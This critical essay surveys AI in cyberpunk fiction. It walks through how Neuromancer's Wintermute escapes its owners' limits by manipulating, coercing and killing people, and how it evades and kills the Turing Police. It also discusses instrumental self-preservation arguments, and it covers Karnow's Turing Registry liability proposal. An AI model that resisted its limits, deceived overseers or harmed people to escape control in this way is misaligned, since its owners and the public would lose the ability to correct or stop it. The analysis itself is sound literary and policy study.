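# Cyberpunk AI from Neuromancer to Ghost in the Shell

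## Cyberpunk fiction and the kinds of evidence it offers about AI

Cyberpunk is a branch of science fiction that combines advanced technology with life at the margins of society. Its stories usually take place in the near future, in computer networks and in cities that large companies control. Its main characters are hackers, thieves, mercenaries and other people at the edge of the law. Artificial minds are also regular characters. They live in the networks, belong to companies or government departments, and often try to escape their owners.

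The American writer Bruce Bethke coined the word "cyberpunk" as the title of a story he wrote in 1980 and published in the magazine *Amazing* in November 1983. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Cyberpunk*, the editor Gardner Dozois then used it to name a literary movement, represented at first chiefly by stories that William Gibson and Bruce Sterling published from about 1981 or 1982 onwards. "Cyber" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. "Punk" comes from 1970s rock music and stands for a young, streetwise hostility to the establishment. Gibson's first novel, *Neuromancer* (1984), set most readers' understanding of the term, and in 1986 Sterling edited the anthology *Mirrorshades*, whose preface is close to a manifesto.

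Cyberpunk had many precursors, including Alfred Bester's *The Stars My Destination* (1956) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The film *Blade Runner* (1982) supplied much of its look, with rain, crowds and giant advertisements. The movement also reacted against the science fiction of clean cities and benevolent engineers represented by Hugo Gernsback, who founded *Amazing* in 1926. An essay on an MIT website quotes Gibson's early story "The Gernsback Continuum", whose narrator sees the white marble city of 1930s futurism and thinks of Hitler Youth propaganda.

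Cyberpunk was short-lived as a literary movement. Lewis Shiner, one of the original group, wrote in the *New York Times* in 1991 that it had become a formula of brain implants, government by multinational corporations and leather-jacketed heroes. Yadav (2023) disagrees in *Cyberpunk's not dead*, pointing to recent games and series and to real work on brain-computer interfaces. Eric Molinsky, who presents the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, found further declarations of the genre's death from 1993, 2008 and 2019. The video game *Cyberpunk 2077* came out in 2020 and has sold more than 25 million copies. Shiner was probably right about the movement, but writers and designers still use its setting and have been putting AIs into it for more than forty years.

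### From the robot to the mind in the network

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers, and most are about servants. Leah Henrickson (2020), reviewing the essay collection *AI Narratives*, writes that its contributors trace this pattern to Homer, whose thinking machines exist only to help their masters and rank above tools but below people. One contributor, Kanta Dihal, argues that tales of AI uprisings retell older accounts of intelligent people used as tools.

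Cyberpunk kept the servant who wants to be free but changed the servant's circumstances. In earlier science fiction, robots had bodies and big computers occupied rooms. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut stops the ship's computer, HAL, by climbing into a compartment and pulling out its modules. A cyberpunk AI acts through a network that spans the planet, so the people who fear it may not know where it is, or even that it is a machine. It also has an owner with money and secrets. In his *Preface to Mirrorshades*, Sterling lists the movement's themes and puts artificial intelligence under "mind invasion", next to brain-computer interfaces and neurochemistry. He was thinking of a technology that gets inside people, and his list does not include robots.

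Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) put a hidden machine mind into a network three years before *Neuromancer*. Its hero, Roger Pollack, is a Californian novelist who is also "Mr. Slippery", a hacker in a shared virtual world called the Other Plane. He enters it through five electrodes on his scalp. The link carries little data, so his imagination builds swamps and stone paths from a few cues, much as a reader builds a scene from a few dozen words. Federal agents learn his real name and force him to hunt another hacker, the Mailman, who has been tampering with the government's computers.

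For thirty years the government has been turning its rules into programs that allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy, and the Mailman has been rewriting those programs. Officials noticed only because a few departments of a commission on screw standards still kept their main copies on paper, and the paper did not match the programs. Officials can directly check only the older departments, where about thirty percent of the programs show changes, and nobody can tell who benefits.

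The Mailman always takes hours or days to reply, so for a long time other hackers assume he is a clown with cheap equipment. At the end Pollack's ally Erythrina, an elderly former military programmer, works out the reason. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small core program meant to live inside larger systems and grow in power and awareness whatever its operators did. Their managers cancelled the project, partly because they feared a Frankenstein and partly because it was slow and expensive. Erythrina guesses that someone left a copy running. The program grew with the networks and eventually became self-aware, but it needed hours of processing for a few seconds of awareness. This made its replies slow, which happened to disguise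 what it was. In several years of running, it had only fifteen or twenty hours of anything like a human mind.

Erythrina thinks the Mailman was taking over the system because its job was "protecting it from everyone-even its owners", not out of malice. She does not think the danger is entirely past, since copies of the kernel may still be hidden in the network. She has adapted the kernel to take a human personality and is gradually moving her own into it so that she will outlive her body.

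### The basic vocabulary

In *True Names*, a government agency owns the machine, and no law about AI plays a part. *Neuromancer* (Gibson, 1984) gives its AI a corporate owner and a legal status. *Neuromancer* also supplied much of the vocabulary that later works reuse.

The matrix, or cyberspace, is the shared computer network that users enter and see as a space. Gibson explains it through a children's television programme as "a consensual hallucination" that billions of people experience daily, a picture of the data in every computer. A hacker such as the hero, Case, straps electrodes to his forehead, switches on a portable "deck" and sees a public energy authority as a stepped scarlet pyramid and a bank as green cubes. ICE, short for "intrusion countermeasures electronics", is the software that defends this data. The New York Public Library has a primitive wall of it, and some private databases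 have none. Black ice can kill the intruder through the connection, and Case's teacher, McCoy Pauley, is famous for having survived brain death behind it. In his acknowledgements, Gibson credits the term ICE to Tom Maddox, another writer in the circle.

A megacorporation is a company with the powers of a state. In *Neuromancer*, Tessier-Ashpool S.A. is a family that owns nearly all of an orbital resort and whose shares have not traded on the open market in over a century. When a burglar steals a jewelled computer terminal from the family home, a courteous assassin visits the dealer who has it, pays him from a Swiss account and asks who brought it in. The burglar is dead within days, and the police are not involved.

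Tessier-Ashpool also owns an AI, Wintermute, which is secretly hiring criminals to help it escape its limits. The Finn, a dealer in stolen software, tells Case that Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, although the company owns its original software and the mainframe in Berne that it runs on. Wintermute is also listed in the Turing Registry, the international register of AIs, whose agents stop anyone from making an AI smarter. Case first assumes that an AI is not allowed any autonomy and that the parent company must be behind the scheme. He is wrong, and Wintermute turns out to be what later works often call a rogue AI, one that acts outside the control of its owner and the law.

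### The main works by date

- 1981: *True Names*, novella, Vinge
- 1984: *Neuromancer*, novel, Gibson
- 1986: *Count Zero*, novel, William Gibson
- 1988: *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, novel, William Gibson
- 1988: *Cyberpunk*, tabletop role-playing game, R. Talsorian Games
- 1989: *Shadowrun*, tabletop role-playing game, FASA
- 1989: *Ghost in the Shell*, manga, Masamune Shirow
- 1995: *Ghost in the Shell*, animated film, Mamoru Oshii
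- 1996: *Idoru*, novel, William Gibson
- 1998: *Serial Experiments Lain*, animated television series, Ryūtarō Nakamura
- 2000: *Deus Ex*, computer game, Ion Storm
- 2002: *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex*, animated television series, Kenji Kamiyama
- 2012: *Psycho-Pass*, animated television series, Production I.G
- 2020: *Agency*, novel, William Gibson
- 2020: *Cyberpunk 2077*, video game, CD Projekt Red

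In the two earliest versions of *Ghost in the Shell*, the Puppet Master is an AI that comes out of government work. Its origin is closer to that of Vinge's NSA program than to that of the AIs owned by Gibson's family firm.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A work of fiction is good evidence of what its author could imagine when writing it. *True Names* shows that by 1981 a writer could conceive of a security program that outlives its project, spreads through a network and turns on its owners while doing its job. It does not show that real AI behaves this way, because Vinge decided what the program, called the Mailman, would do. A careful plot may still work as a thought experiment, but its reasoning has to be convincing regardless of how the story ends. It also matters which character makes a claim. The Mailman's history is Erythrina's reconstruction, and she calls the stray copy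 a guess.

What makers say about their work is evidence of what they knew and intended, or at least of what they remember. It is particularly useful for countering claims that they predicted the future. History of Information's *"Cyberspace" Popularized* quotes Gibson saying in a documentary from 2000 that "cyberspace", a word he had coined in a 1982 story, struck him as an effective buzzword, "evocative and essentially meaningless". In an account that Random House published, he recalls typing *Neuromancer* on an old manual typewriter, driven partly by resentment at what science fiction had become. UNC Charlotte's *Plan for the Day*, a teacher's notes for a university class on Gibson and Sterling, gives the usual scholarly position that an author's intention is relevant to a work's meaning but does not settle it. Sterling's preface, which admits that the typical cyberpunk writer "does not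 exist", needs more caution than most such statements because he was promoting a movement he belonged to.

Criticism shows what trained readers have found in a work and how well they can support it, but it cannot establish that an interpretation is true of machines. Good critics also find very different things in the same book. Yadav reads the AIs in Gibson's Neuromancer as carriers of a spiritual hope of transcendence, while Hugh O'Connell, a scholar Molinsky interviewed, sees in the novel an early picture of companies that harvest data and sell the patterns. Passages in the novel support both readings. Critics also make claims that a reader can check, and some are not quite right. Yadav describes Wintermute as acting against its creators' wishes, but Case concludes at the end that a member of the family that created it must have built in the drive for freedom.

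People outside fiction sometimes take an idea from a story and name their source. Programmers did so early. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, has entries for "ice", "jack in" and "cyberspace". Its entry *cyberpunk* says that Gibson's ignorance of computers made his hackers both irritatingly naive and tremendously stimulating, and its note on *True Names ... and Other Dangers* reports that Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, used to say the title story "expresses the spirit of hacking best". The lawyer Curtis Karnow took the idea of a Turing registry for a proposal about liability. Such borrowing proves that a story gave particular people a word or a model, but not that the model was good or that they wouldn't have arrived at it anyway. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in *SFRA Review*, suggests that science fiction may steer the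 course of AI technology, and that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful applications. Both are plausible, but general possibilities are much weaker evidence of influence than a lawyer's citation.

The remaining method is to compare the fiction with real systems and laws, which can show exactly where they agree and differ. Gabriel Recchia does this in *AI Narratives*. In Henrickson's summary of the result, AI on screen fails through malfunctioning circuits and rebellion, while real AI fails by following its instructions too well, like the system that threw a pancake high to keep it in the air as long as possible. By that test, the Mailman is a fairly realistic failure, because it resembles the pancake case more than a robot revolt.

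A resemblance does not make a story a forecast, however. Readers can easily count a novel's hits and forget its misses. Gibson also assumed in *Neuromancer* that Japan would keep rising as the great high-tech power. O'Connell dislikes judging science fiction by what it got right, and Anna McFarlane, another contributor to *AI Narratives*, argues that cyberpunk is a diagnosis of the technology of its own time and does not aim to predict. If the people who build or regulate AI have read the books, a real register of AIs that looked like Gibson's might be evidence of what its designers read when they were young, and only weak evidence of his foresight.

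## How Wintermute gets free in Neuromancer

*Neuromancer* is mostly the story of a burglary. Wintermute hires the burglars to remove its own built-in limits. The plot can be hard to follow on a first reading because Wintermute tells each person it uses only part of the scheme. Put in order, the events form a fairly careful account of how a confined mind might get out with human help.

### What holds Wintermute

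Wintermute is one of two Tessier-Ashpool AIs designed as a pair. The other, Neuromancer, runs on a mainframe in Rio de Janeiro. In its first long conversation with Case, Wintermute says that dealing with it is like dealing with a small part of the left brain of a man with severed lobes. The whole it belongs to does not exist yet. The two machines seem to connect through the Villa Straylight, the family's home at the tip of their orbital resort, Freeside.

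Wintermute's hardware also limits its intelligence. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of the late McCoy Pauley, tells Case that the real job is probably to cut "the hard-wired shackles" that keep Wintermute from getting any smarter. This limit is also a legal one, which the Turing agents enforce.

To free Wintermute, someone has to speak a password to the family's jewelled computer terminal, a talking head in a small room at the core of Straylight. This requirement shapes the plot, because Wintermute doesn't know the password and cannot learn it. Even if Case told it the word, it still would not know, because its ignorance is built into the hardware. Wintermute says this ignorance is basically what defines it.

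The word must also arrive just as a hacker breaks through the ICE around the family's core systems, so Wintermute needs both a thief with the password and a hacker with a good program. According to the Flatline, the two AIs generate that ICE. Wintermute is therefore paying criminals to break a defence it helps maintain and apparently cannot stop maintaining.

Some of the obstacles are more ordinary. Wintermute can work electronic locks, drones and gardening robots all over Freeside, but it needs a person to open an old mechanical lock, and it cannot override the basic program that controls the villa's gate. It complains that the family's fondness for nineteenth-century things has always got in its way.

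### Two minds with different abilities

Wintermute is good at sorting information and acting on it. It says that it does not really plan in the human sense but improvises, and that it prefers "situations to plans". In practice, it watches for years until a useful accident happens and then exploits it.

Whenever Wintermute talks to Case, it takes the form of a person he knows: the smuggler Julius Deane, the pimp Lonny Zone or, most often, the Finn. It builds the rooms where they meet from Case's memories. These likenesses deceive people, but Wintermute insists that they are not masks. It needs a model of a real personality to communicate at all, because it has little personality of its own.

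Wintermute also says that it can access people's memories but that nobody can read a mind, so it has to guess what living people will do. It tells Case and the Flatline that everything would be simple if people were all like the Flatline, which always does what Wintermute expects.

Neuromancer's strengths are the opposite of Wintermute's. The unsigned student essay *Something Bigger* draws the contrast from the novel's late chapters, where Neuromancer appears to Case as a boy on a beach, a form it composed for itself, and says that it creates its own personality and needs no mask. It can also hold human personalities in a state where they go on living and believe themselves real, whereas the Flatline knows that it is only a recording. The essay concludes that Wintermute exists by doing and Neuromancer by being. In the university teaching notes *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*,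 Taciuch similarly calls Wintermute the planner and Neuromancer the personality, and adds that Wintermute has no self until the two join. That last claim goes a little beyond the novel, in which Wintermute admits only that it doesn't have "much" of what Case would call a personality.

### Marie-France's design

Marie-France Tessier, who founded the family with her husband Ashpool, had the two AIs built. Her daughter 3Jane explains why to Molly, the mercenary on Case's team. Marie-France wanted the family to live in symbiosis with its AIs, which would make the corporate decisions. Family members would spend most of their lives in something like animal bliss and suffer full self-awareness only in certain heightened states. Marie-France regarded the evolution of the forebrain as a sort of sidestep.

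Ashpool killed her before she could carry this out, and the family lost its direction. Its members now take turns in frozen sleep while their fortune is managed without them. Wintermute shows Case a wasps' nest from one of his memories and says it is the closest thing Case knows to what the family wanted to be. It tells Molly that it could have got out long ago if the family had succeeded.

Marie-France probably also gave Wintermute its wish to merge with its other half. The novel never shows her doing so, but Case concludes that she did, which fits what Wintermute tells him. It compares itself to a salmon, which has to swim upstream. It says it is under a compulsion and still doesn't know why, despite having thought about it at enormous length.

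Why she built two minds when she wanted one is less clear. Taciuch supposes that the AIs were separated because the Turing police would not allow them to merge. *Something Bigger* suggests that she split them herself to get around the law. On this reading, Wintermute strives to grow without knowing what it is striving for, and Neuromancer could improve itself but has no desire to, so neither quite breaks the rules. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for the strangest feature of the design, the ignorance built into Wintermute. It is still a guess, though, and the trick would not have worked for long, since the Turing agents who catch Case charge him with conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence.

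### Recruiting the people

The oldest part of the scheme that the novel reveals involves a key that someone lost in Straylight twenty years before the burglary. Wintermute then had little power beyond the villa's security and housekeeping systems, but through these it could see where everything was and how things moved. It got an eight-year-old boy to leave the key in a storeroom drawer, then killed him so that nobody else would find it, although he cannot have understood what he was doing. Molly tells this story without much comment as she collects the key.

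Wintermute then needed a human representative. Colonel Willis Corto was the survivor of Screaming Fist, a wartime raid on a Soviet computer centre. His superiors had betrayed the raid, and after years of crime and violence he was catatonic in a French institution, where an experimental programme gave patients small computers. Wintermute reached him through his computer and built a new personality, Armitage, on top of his obsessions. Corto could not consent. Armitage does not seem to know who he used to be, and when he has no task he sits and stares at the wall. But he can do things an AI in Berne cannot, such as renting a hotel suite, shaking hands with a surgeon or threatening someone in person.

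Case is easy to recruit because he has nothing left. His former employers caught him stealing and damaged his nervous system with a toxin, so he can no longer enter the matrix. Armitage has a computer model of Case's behaviour, which predicts that he will get himself killed within a month, and offers to repair him. Case demands to hear the terms at once, but he enters the clinic without knowing what the job is. After the operation, he learns that the surgeons have also put slowly dissolving sacs of the same toxin in his arteries. Armitage will give him the enzyme that makes them harmless only if he finishes the job. Otherwise, the toxin will cripple him again.

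Wintermute gives itself away by paying too much for the gift, which is one of the more realistic touches in the book. It pays the clinic in Chiba with the program that explains how to do the operation, and this knowledge puts the surgeons about three years ahead of their competitors. The clinic's owner applies for seven basic patents and ends up controlling three large medical research consortiums. A backstreet surgeon does not usually rise so fast, and this first attracts the Turing agents' attention. One of them tells Case that it may have been Wintermute's first mistake.

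Molly works for money. She has mirrored lenses over her eyes and blades under her fingernails, and she is the only member of the team who asks early on who is behind Armitage. She pays a gang called the Panther Moderns to find out, and they come back with Wintermute's name. Neither she nor Case quits after learning who the client is, although they still don't know what will happen if they succeed.

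Wintermute also manipulates Molly's and Case's feelings. At a restaurant in Freeside, Peter Riviera, an illusionist who can project whatever he imagines, assembles a false Molly piece by piece. The show brings back her worst memories, from a brothel that rented out her body while she was unconscious. Molly suspects that Wintermute wants her to hate Riviera so that she'll go after him. It openly tells Case that he has to hate somebody before the job is over. Case also suspects it of ordering the murder of his former girlfriend, Linda Lee. It denies this, and Case has no other evidence.

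Riviera is on the team because of 3Jane. She can tamper with the villa's entrances, which Wintermute cannot, but she is too bored to open the door for an ordinary thief. Riviera is handsome and cruel, and according to his file he can enjoy sex only if he is betraying the person he desires. Armitage bribes a Turkish secret policeman to help capture him, and the team controls him by rationing his drugs. Riviera gets his invitation and talks 3Jane into letting Molly in without telling her why. Wintermute meant to rely on this habitual traitor only briefly. Molly was supposed to get him out of the way as soon as she arrived.

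Transport comes from Zion, an orbital settlement of Rastafarians. Wintermute speaks to its elders as an unknown voice on the radio and plays them dub, their worship music, which Case thinks it put together from their own recordings. It tells them to help Molly and to send a particular pilot, Maelcum, with his tug. EBSCO's *Neuromancer by William Gibson* notes that the elders distrust it because scripture warns of a false prophet in the last days. They send Maelcum, but also a second man to watch over the tug. They are the only people in the book who consider that Wintermute might be lying about what it is and take a precaution.

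### The break-in

Case attacks the ICE with a Chinese military program, Kuang Grade Mark Eleven. The program comes from a firm in Frankfurt, and Case traces the firm's ownership through several companies to Tessier-Ashpool, so the family has in effect paid for an attack on itself. Wintermute relies on ignorance throughout the corporate structure, where nobody seems to check what the subsidiaries ship.

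Kuang is a slow virus. It approaches the ICE gradually and changes until its surface exactly matches the surface it touches. Its main programs then start to confuse the logic on the other side. The process takes about six hours and avoids the alarms that drilling a hole in the ICE would set off. Before breaking into the family's systems, Case and the Flatline look at themselves from a nearby point in the matrix and find that they are invisible.

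The Turing agents arrest Case before he can start. As they walk him across a bridge, a small unmanned aircraft from Freeside's security system kills one agent and sweeps another over the edge, and a gardening robot kills the third. Wintermute says afterwards that it had to do this because the agents would have killed Case without hesitation. This has some truth, since one of them had just told Case to come along or die.

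Time is short because the family has begun to notice. Its computers have woken Ashpool from thirty years of frozen sleep to tell him that the AIs have gone mad. Another family member is on his way back from Australia, and the Flatline suspects that Wintermute arranged the business that took him there. Wintermute keeps stopping the villa's security systems from going to full alert.

Ashpool does nothing about the AIs. He murders a young woman and takes an overdose. Molly finds him by accident and shoots him with a poisoned dart while he is dying. Wintermute later explains that 3Jane finally pushed him to suicide by tampering with the program that controlled Ashpool's frozen sleep, and admits that it gave her "the odd hint". It had not expected Molly to walk in on him.

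Then Armitage breaks down. Wintermute had warned Case that he would be stable for only another day or so, and now Corto returns, believing he is still escaping from the raid. He strangles the pilot of the team's yacht and launches its lifeboat with a hatch open. Wintermute overrides the safety system that should have prevented the launch, and Corto dies in space. Corto, the boy and the three agents are the five people Wintermute kills directly. Another fourteen died in a riot that the team provoked while stealing the Flatline recording.

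Corto, who was supposed to give Case the enzyme, dies before doing so. Case demands it from Wintermute, which had told Armitage what to use. Wintermute prefers to "let the deal stand" until the job is done, so the threat still holds after Corto's death.

A guard broke Molly's leg during the earlier theft, and the plan nearly fails when the leg gives way as she attacks Riviera and 3Jane. (According to EBSCO, 3Jane's bodyguard, Hideo, wounds her, but in the novel she collapses before he touches her.) Riviera has by now sided with 3Jane, and Wintermute asks Case and Maelcum to go in, kill him and get the word. Maelcum's elders have already told him to leave, but he stays, partly out of loyalty and partly because he considers the place an evil he ought to fight. Wintermute had asked the elders for Maelcum in particular, but its threats and payments are not why he stays.

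### The word and the merger

3Jane knows the word, and nobody can get it from her without at least some cooperation. Case wins her over by describing the grey beach where Neuromancer trapped him with a living Linda Lee when he connected to Straylight's systems. 3Jane recognises it as the Moroccan shore where her mother worked out her philosophy. Riviera loses his hold on her and tries to shoot Case. Hideo disarms him and, when Riviera blinds him with a projection, can hunt just as well without his eyes. Molly had already poisoned Riviera's drugs.

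Case and Molly take 3Jane to the jewelled head and press her to say the password. Case doesn't know what she would be releasing, but he argues that the family will otherwise go on repeating itself, and that saying the password will at least change something. She says it while he steers Kuang through the last of the ICE. Wintermute and Neuromancer then become one mind.

The joined entity keeps its bargains, so Case gets rid of the toxin and the survivors get their money. *Something Bigger* points out that the entity also alters the Turing records so that the rules no longer apply to it. Later it talks to Case again, still using the Finn's face, and says that it is no longer Wintermute but the whole matrix. When Case asks whether it is running the world, it answers that "things aren't different" and that it talks to its own kind. It has found another mind like itself, in the Centauri system,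 in old recordings of radio signals.

### Would any capable AI have done the same?

Wintermute can be read as a general warning that a clever enough machine will fight whatever holds it. A well-known argument in AI safety, made by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and developed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), reaches a similar conclusion. An AI with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, will win more games if it has more computing power, and none if somebody switches it off or gives it another goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources, protect itself and avoid restriction, even though nobody gave it a desire for freedom. The same holds for nearly any other goal. Neither paper claims that every AI must behave this way. Omohundro expected these tendencies unless designers took explicit steps against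 them, and Bostrom presented them as likely across a wide range of goals.

If Case is right about Marie-France, she made the merger Wintermute's purpose, and the removal of its limits comes with the merger. Wintermute does not reason its way from some other purpose to the need to be free. The novel is closer to a story about a designer who gave her machine a dangerous goal and then died. It therefore cannot be evidence, even as a thought experiment, that an AI without such a built-in drive would try to escape.

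Wintermute's readiness to disappear fits Omohundro and Bostrom's account, in which an AI protects itself mainly because it has to exist to reach its goal. Wintermute tells Case that it will cease to exist once the word is spoken, although it later says that its parts will survive in something much bigger. If its goal is to become part of something else, it has no reason to hold back at the last step. Until then, it guards itself as fiercely as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict.

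Wintermute's methods support the argument much better. Nothing in the book suggests that Marie-France told it to murder a child, or to cripple a hacker if he disobeyed. She seems to have given it one wish, and it worked out for itself that money, control over machines, a human front, and the removal of witnesses and police would be useful. It also shows no particular malice. It talks about Corto's death much as a manager might talk about a regrettable dismissal. This is the part of the story that a safety researcher could use, but with caution, because Gibson was writing a thriller and needed killings whether or not a real machine would find them necessary.

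Neuromancer, the novel's other AI, is a counterexample to the idea that any capable AI will fight its limits. It has the same owner as Wintermute and apparently comparable power, but it doesn't want the merger. *Wintermute, Neuromancer and Manipulation* (2015), a post on a university course blog, describes Wintermute as made to merge and Neuromancer as wanting to remain on its own. Neuromancer tries to stop the burglary by offering Case a life on the beach with Linda Lee, insisting that living there is really living, but Case walks away.

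Taciuch asks whether Neuromancer resists because it was programmed to or because, being a personality, it wants to survive. If it was programmed to resist, then both AIs are just doing what their makers built them to do, and we can't learn anything from the book about what capable minds want in general. If it wants to survive, it is a counterexample to the simple warning that a clever machine will not accept its limits, because Neuromancer does accept them. But it also fights a change that would end it as it is, which Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of almost any AI with goals of its own. I think the second reading fits the novel better, since Neuromancer talks about the merger as a death.

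Even so, Neuromancer resists only weakly. *Something Bigger* observes that it could presumably have killed Case, Molly or Armitage, as Wintermute killed the Turing agents, and attributes its failure to do so to a lack of drive. Neuromancer is the AI in Rio whose defences stopped Pauley's brain years earlier, so it seems able to kill an intruder, but it doesn't arrange events in the outside world as Wintermute does. It may also have had less to fear than it thought, since in the book's last pages Case sees the boy from the beach, Linda Lee and himself as three small figures far off in the matrix.

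## The Turing Police in the novel and in real proposals

The three agents who arrest Case in Freeside work for the Turing Registry, named after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer in 1936. *Neuromancer* never sets out the Registry's rules in one place. The reader learns them from a fence, a dead hacker and the agents themselves. The rules form a fairly complete policy, with a register, a forbidden act, investigators, a trial and a means of execution. The policy fails badly in the novel, but a lawyer borrowed the Registry's name in 1996 for a plan to insure software, and in June 2026 a commentator thought the policy was coming true.

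### The rules

The Registry gives each AI a number and seems easy to consult. In Gibson's novel, the Finn needs about ten minutes to find Wintermute's entry. Years earlier, Pauley ran into unusually dense ICE in Rio and had his computer look up the system behind it. The Registry listed that system as an AI whose mainframe belonged to a French company.

AIs on the register have some rights. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship under a law the Finn calls the Swiss equivalent of "the Act of '53", which nobody explains. The Flatline finds the citizenship funny because Tessier-Ashpool still owns the software and the mainframe. The Flatline compares it to owning a man's brain and everything he knows while his thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

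According to the Flatline, an AI is allowed to work hard and buy itself time to write cookbooks, but not to look for ways to make itself smarter. If it starts to, the Registry will wipe it within a nanosecond, because every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", apparently a device that erases the machine with a pulse. Nobody in the novel fires one at an AI, and the Flatline may only be repeating hacker rumors.

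Anyone who helps an AI can be charged separately with conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence. The agents can therefore arrest Case before he has augmented anything, even though he says he doesn't know what the target is.

The agents' powers come from treaties. When Case asks whether they have jurisdiction in Freeside and whether the local security force should be there, an agent named Roland says that the treaties allow a great deal of flexibility and that the agents create more when they need it. They first let Case choose between extradition to Switzerland, as a witness in the trial of an AI, and extradition to the eastern United States, to answer for data theft and the fourteen deaths in the riot. A few minutes later they withdraw the choice and tell him that he must testify in Geneva or Michèle, the agent with the pistol, will shoot him on the spot.

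Michèle also gives the book's only extended justification for the law. She tells Case that he has "no care for your species", that people dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years, and that such pacts have only now become possible. In her view, helping an AI free itself and grow is a kind of treason, whatever the AI goes on to do. She doesn't accuse Wintermute of hurting anyone.

Later writers kept the idea of a police force for AIs. The *Cyberpunk* games have NetWatch, which keeps rogue AIs behind a barrier called the Blackwall, and the philosopher Nick Land wrote about "Turing cops".

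### Why the agents fail

The agents do good police work. The Chiba clinic's sudden wealth in patents leads them to Case. They follow him to the Sprawl, the urban region of the eastern United States, lose him, and find him again as he leaves for Istanbul. They then trace him back to the riot at Sense/Net, the media company that owned the Flatline recording. Sense/Net takes an inventory at their request and finds the recording missing. Their job is very easy in Istanbul because Molly has offended Armitage's contact in the secret police.

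All of this evidence concerns people and property, and none comes from observing Wintermute's thinking, which is what the law restricts. Early on, the Flatline tells Case that it can't see how anyone would distinguish the parent company's moves from those the AI makes on its own. Tessier-Ashpool trades through layers of subsidiaries, and an AI giving orders in the company's name looks from outside like the company doing business, so a regulator who watches owners will have trouble noticing when they have lost control.

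The register also seems to list the wrong thing. It has one AI with a mainframe in Berne and another with one in Rio. Wintermute tells Case that he is confusing the Berne mainframe with the Wintermute entity, which is itself only part of something that does not exist yet. The law ought to address that combined mind, but a register can't list it before it exists.

The agents are also late. The clinic's patents, their first clue, appear only after Wintermute has found Corto, built Armitage and paid for Case's surgery. The novel doesn't explain why the agents don't destroy Wintermute as soon as they suspect it. Its citizenship may be the reason, since they want Case's testimony for a trial and so presumably need proof. In that case, they couldn't act within a nanosecond, as the Flatline claims, even with a weapon that can fire instantly, because a court in Geneva would have to hear witnesses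 first.

The Turing agents' last mistake is arresting Case in Freeside, where Wintermute controls the machines that kill them. Armitage, who the agents said was already in custody, is soon free on his yacht, and Case guesses that Wintermute dealt with his captors too. The Flatline expects more agents to come in force, but none arrive in time to stop the break-in. An inspector with access to the mainframe in Berne might have done better, and at the least, nobody should try to police an AI in a place where it runs the security system.

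The novel does not seem to say that the same law is why Marie-France had two AIs built when she wanted one mind. The Finn, the Flatline, the agents and Wintermute all talk about the law or the design, but none of them gives the law as the reason for the split. Some readers think it was the reason, which is a reasonable guess because two AIs that each stay within the limit attract no attention until somebody joins them.

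### Karnow's Turing Registry

Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, borrowed the Registry's name for a much more peaceful institution. His "Turing Registry", proposed in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996), would certify software and pay for the damage it did. In a footnote to the name, he cites *Neuromancer* and writes that "apostles of the master will recognize the source". He had presented a summary the year before at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas.

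Karnow was trying to solve a problem in accident law. A person who sues over an injury usually has to prove proximate cause. The defendant's conduct must be connected to the injury closely enough to justify holding the defendant responsible, and not just be one of the countless things without which the injury would not have happened. American courts decide this largely by asking whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. Karnow expected networks of cooperating programs to make that question impossible to answer.

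Karnow's example is Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system made up of many small programs running on aircraft, in satellites and in control towers. Manufacturers, pilots and Alef itself wrote these programs, which join and leave the system all the time. Alef might misclassify a plane's sudden loss of height as a fuel problem when the cause was a near miss with another plane. Or it might infer that collision warnings always come long before a collision is likely, and start to route traffic too close to obstacles. No programmer could have foreseen the particular mistake, and the combination of programs that made it may no longer exist by the time anyone sues. Strict limits on Alef's decisions would prevent some accidents, but Karnow thinks they would also make it useless, because people would use such a system precisely for judgments they could not make in advance.

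Under his scheme, a developer submits a program to the Registry, which estimates the risk and quotes a premium. The premium rises with the program's intelligence, by which he means roughly how creative it is, how readily it reacts to other programs and how many different situations it can handle. Once the developer has paid, the Registry inserts an encrypted warranty into the program. Airlines, hotels and other businesses then refuse to deal with any program that lacks one. If enough businesses do this, developers have to join, so the system needs no police to enforce it.

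Karnow's main example is a program that learns its owner's travel habits and books trips by dealing with the programs of airlines and hotels. The Registry would want to know several things about it:

- how likely it is to deal with programs outside the travel business
- whether it contains a virus
- how well it responds to remote instructions
- how quickly it cancels itself after entering another network
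- how much supervision it needs, and what it can decide alone

Certification would be very expensive for a program that could interact with the national power grid or the controls of a nuclear plant, and presumably cheap for one that can do little except book rooms.

Suppose the travel program then reserves five floors of a hotel over Christmas, to be safe. In an ordinary lawsuit, the hotel would have to pick a defendant and show that this person should have foreseen the harm. The developer could blame the traveller's instructions, the traveller could blame the developer, and both could blame a misleading message from an airline's program. Under Karnow's scheme, the hotel has to show only that a certified program was in fact one of the causes, and the Registry pays regardless of who was at fault. Karnow distinguishes this from ordinary insurance, which excludes some losses, such as those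 the policyholder caused on purpose. Disputes over exclusions would raise the question of proximate cause again.

Karnow acknowledges that the Registry would not end litigation, since businesses could sue it for refusing to pay and programmers could sue it for refusing to certify them. It might not help people outside the system, such as neighbours who lose their electricity because Alef takes it to keep running. It would also have to decide which losses to cover. A corrupted database is an easy case, but an air crash may also lower the share price of a company that makes radar parts. Karnow suggests that contracts could limit payment to immediate damage.

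Checking the programs would be hard too. Karnow replies that the Registry only has to estimate a program's chance of dangerous behaviour over the long run. It does not have to predict what the program will do on a given day, just as a life insurer does not have to predict when a particular customer will die. He says that whether anyone could make such estimates is a technical question beyond his article.

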